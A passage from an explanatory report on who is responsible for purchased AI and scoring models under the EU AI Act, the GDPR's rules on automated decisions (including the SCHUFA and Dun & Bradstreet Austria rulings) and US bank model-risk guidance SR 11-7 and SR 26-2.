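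The provider must write down much of what she would need. Its technical file must explain the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system is designed to optimise for. However, the provider prepares this file for the authorities, and deployers have no general right to see it. Article 25 gives the supermarket access to technical documentation only once it has become the provider, when it is already responsible for a system it could not fully inspect beforehand.

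On one reading, the EU AI Act does not make deployers responsible for a system's original design. Providers must manage risks, test their systems and correct faults. Their data duties also cover assumptions about what the data measure, so they apply to a poorly defined outcome. Under Article 14, human oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. On this reading, the overseer is a final safeguard and does not have to redo the provider's work.

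This is a good way to decide who is to blame for a fault, but it does less to ensure that someone notices it. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outside body has to examine the system before sale the way the FDA examined the iLet. The provider also doesn't see how the applicants its system scored turn out unless its customers report back. The supermarket has those records, but someone there has to compare them with the scores.

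Article 6 exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk duties if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only support a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a supporting tool decisive in practice. Their objection is sound, but it matters less for hiring scores, because the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

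### Modified general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for builders of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. A business that fine-tunes one of these models might become the provider of a new model, and would then have to document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025.

Under the guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the business cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others. Its duties as provider cover only the modification.

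Very few businesses will reach this threshold. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and the supermarket fine-tunes it with 10<sup>20</sup>. The supermarket would need 100,000 times as much computing power to become the model's provider. Writing a system prompt involves no training, so no prompt could reach the threshold.

Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A small amount of training could change how a model ranks applicants. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also notes that the guidelines don't specify who must make sure that smaller modifications comply with the Act, which could mean that nobody updates the model's documentation.

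These rules apply to the model, while Article 25 applies to the system built on it. The supermarket can therefore fall far below the computing threshold and still be the provider of a high-risk hiring system. It is then responsible for how the system treats applicants, even though someone else did almost all of the training.

### Explaining an automated credit decision

People affected by a model have rights under a different EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision can still fall under this rule even if an employee approves each result. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet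 the AI Act's oversight duties and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR.

On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what people may learn about such decisions, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, and the company argued that its method was a trade secret.

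The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so sending her a complex formula would not be enough. A company might be able to comply by showing how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. In Loomis, by contrast, nobody had to show the secret weights to anyone, including the judges.

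Such an explanation could reveal the empty income box in the loan example. If the bank told a refused applicant that a monthly income of 3,000 would have raised her score from 52 to 67, she would see that it had misread her income. But this kind of explanation varies only the applicant's data, so it would not show the effect of the outcome definition.

The duty to explain falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Dun & Bradstreet Austria calculated its scores itself, so it had to explain them. If a bank runs a purchased model on its own customers' data, the bank is normally the controller. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a company that only supplies a system usually has no influence over how customers process data with it. The bank may then have to explain a model whose workings it does not know, so before buying, it should make sure the contract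 requires the supplier to provide the information needed for an explanation.

### American rules on purchased bank models

American bank supervisors have long expected banks to examine the models they buy. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The version from the OCC (2011) advised banks to apply the same principles to purchased models as to their own. A bank was supposed to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the model, including the model's assumptions and limitations. It was also supposed to check whether the training data resembled its own customers.

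Vendors often kept their code secret, so the guidance recommended testing a model from outside through sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which compares its results with those of another model. For a sensitivity analysis, the bank in the loan example could enter the same invented application several times, first with the income box empty and then with incomes of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 a month. If the empty box gave the same score as 1,000, the bank would have found the fault without seeing any code. This method could not reveal a poor outcome definition, so the bank would have to ask the vendor about that.

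The guidance also said that a model probably needed revision if staff often overrode it or if their overrides consistently improved the results. A bank that recorded these overrides could use them together as grounds for demanding a redesign. If a model's faults were too serious to fix, the bank was supposed to reject it.

On 17 April 2026, the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the main principle and describes sound practice as understanding a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and then monitoring its results.

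| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased models | The bank should require evidence from the vendor | Sound practice includes understanding the model, though the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods |
| Overrides | The bank should record and analyse them | Not mentioned |
| If the vendor stops supporting the model | The bank should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
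| Banks it mainly concerns | Practices should suit the bank's size and use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the new guidance, so they can no longer object just because it skipped a recommended check. They can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices, which gives large banks a reason to test their models.

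The American guidance makes the bank responsible for checking whether a purchased model is sound, and puts no duties on the vendor. The AI Act puts duties on the vendor but gives the vendor's customers less reason to investigate the design before they buy. A bank that followed the American approach might well find the empty-box fault sooner, but only the vendor could correct it inside the model, and a small bank might have too little bargaining power to insist on a correction.

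The new American guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the supervisors consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore does not apply to a bank's language-model assistant, although the supervisors still expect the bank to choose suitable controls. The OCC announced the guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it said that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described that request as planned.
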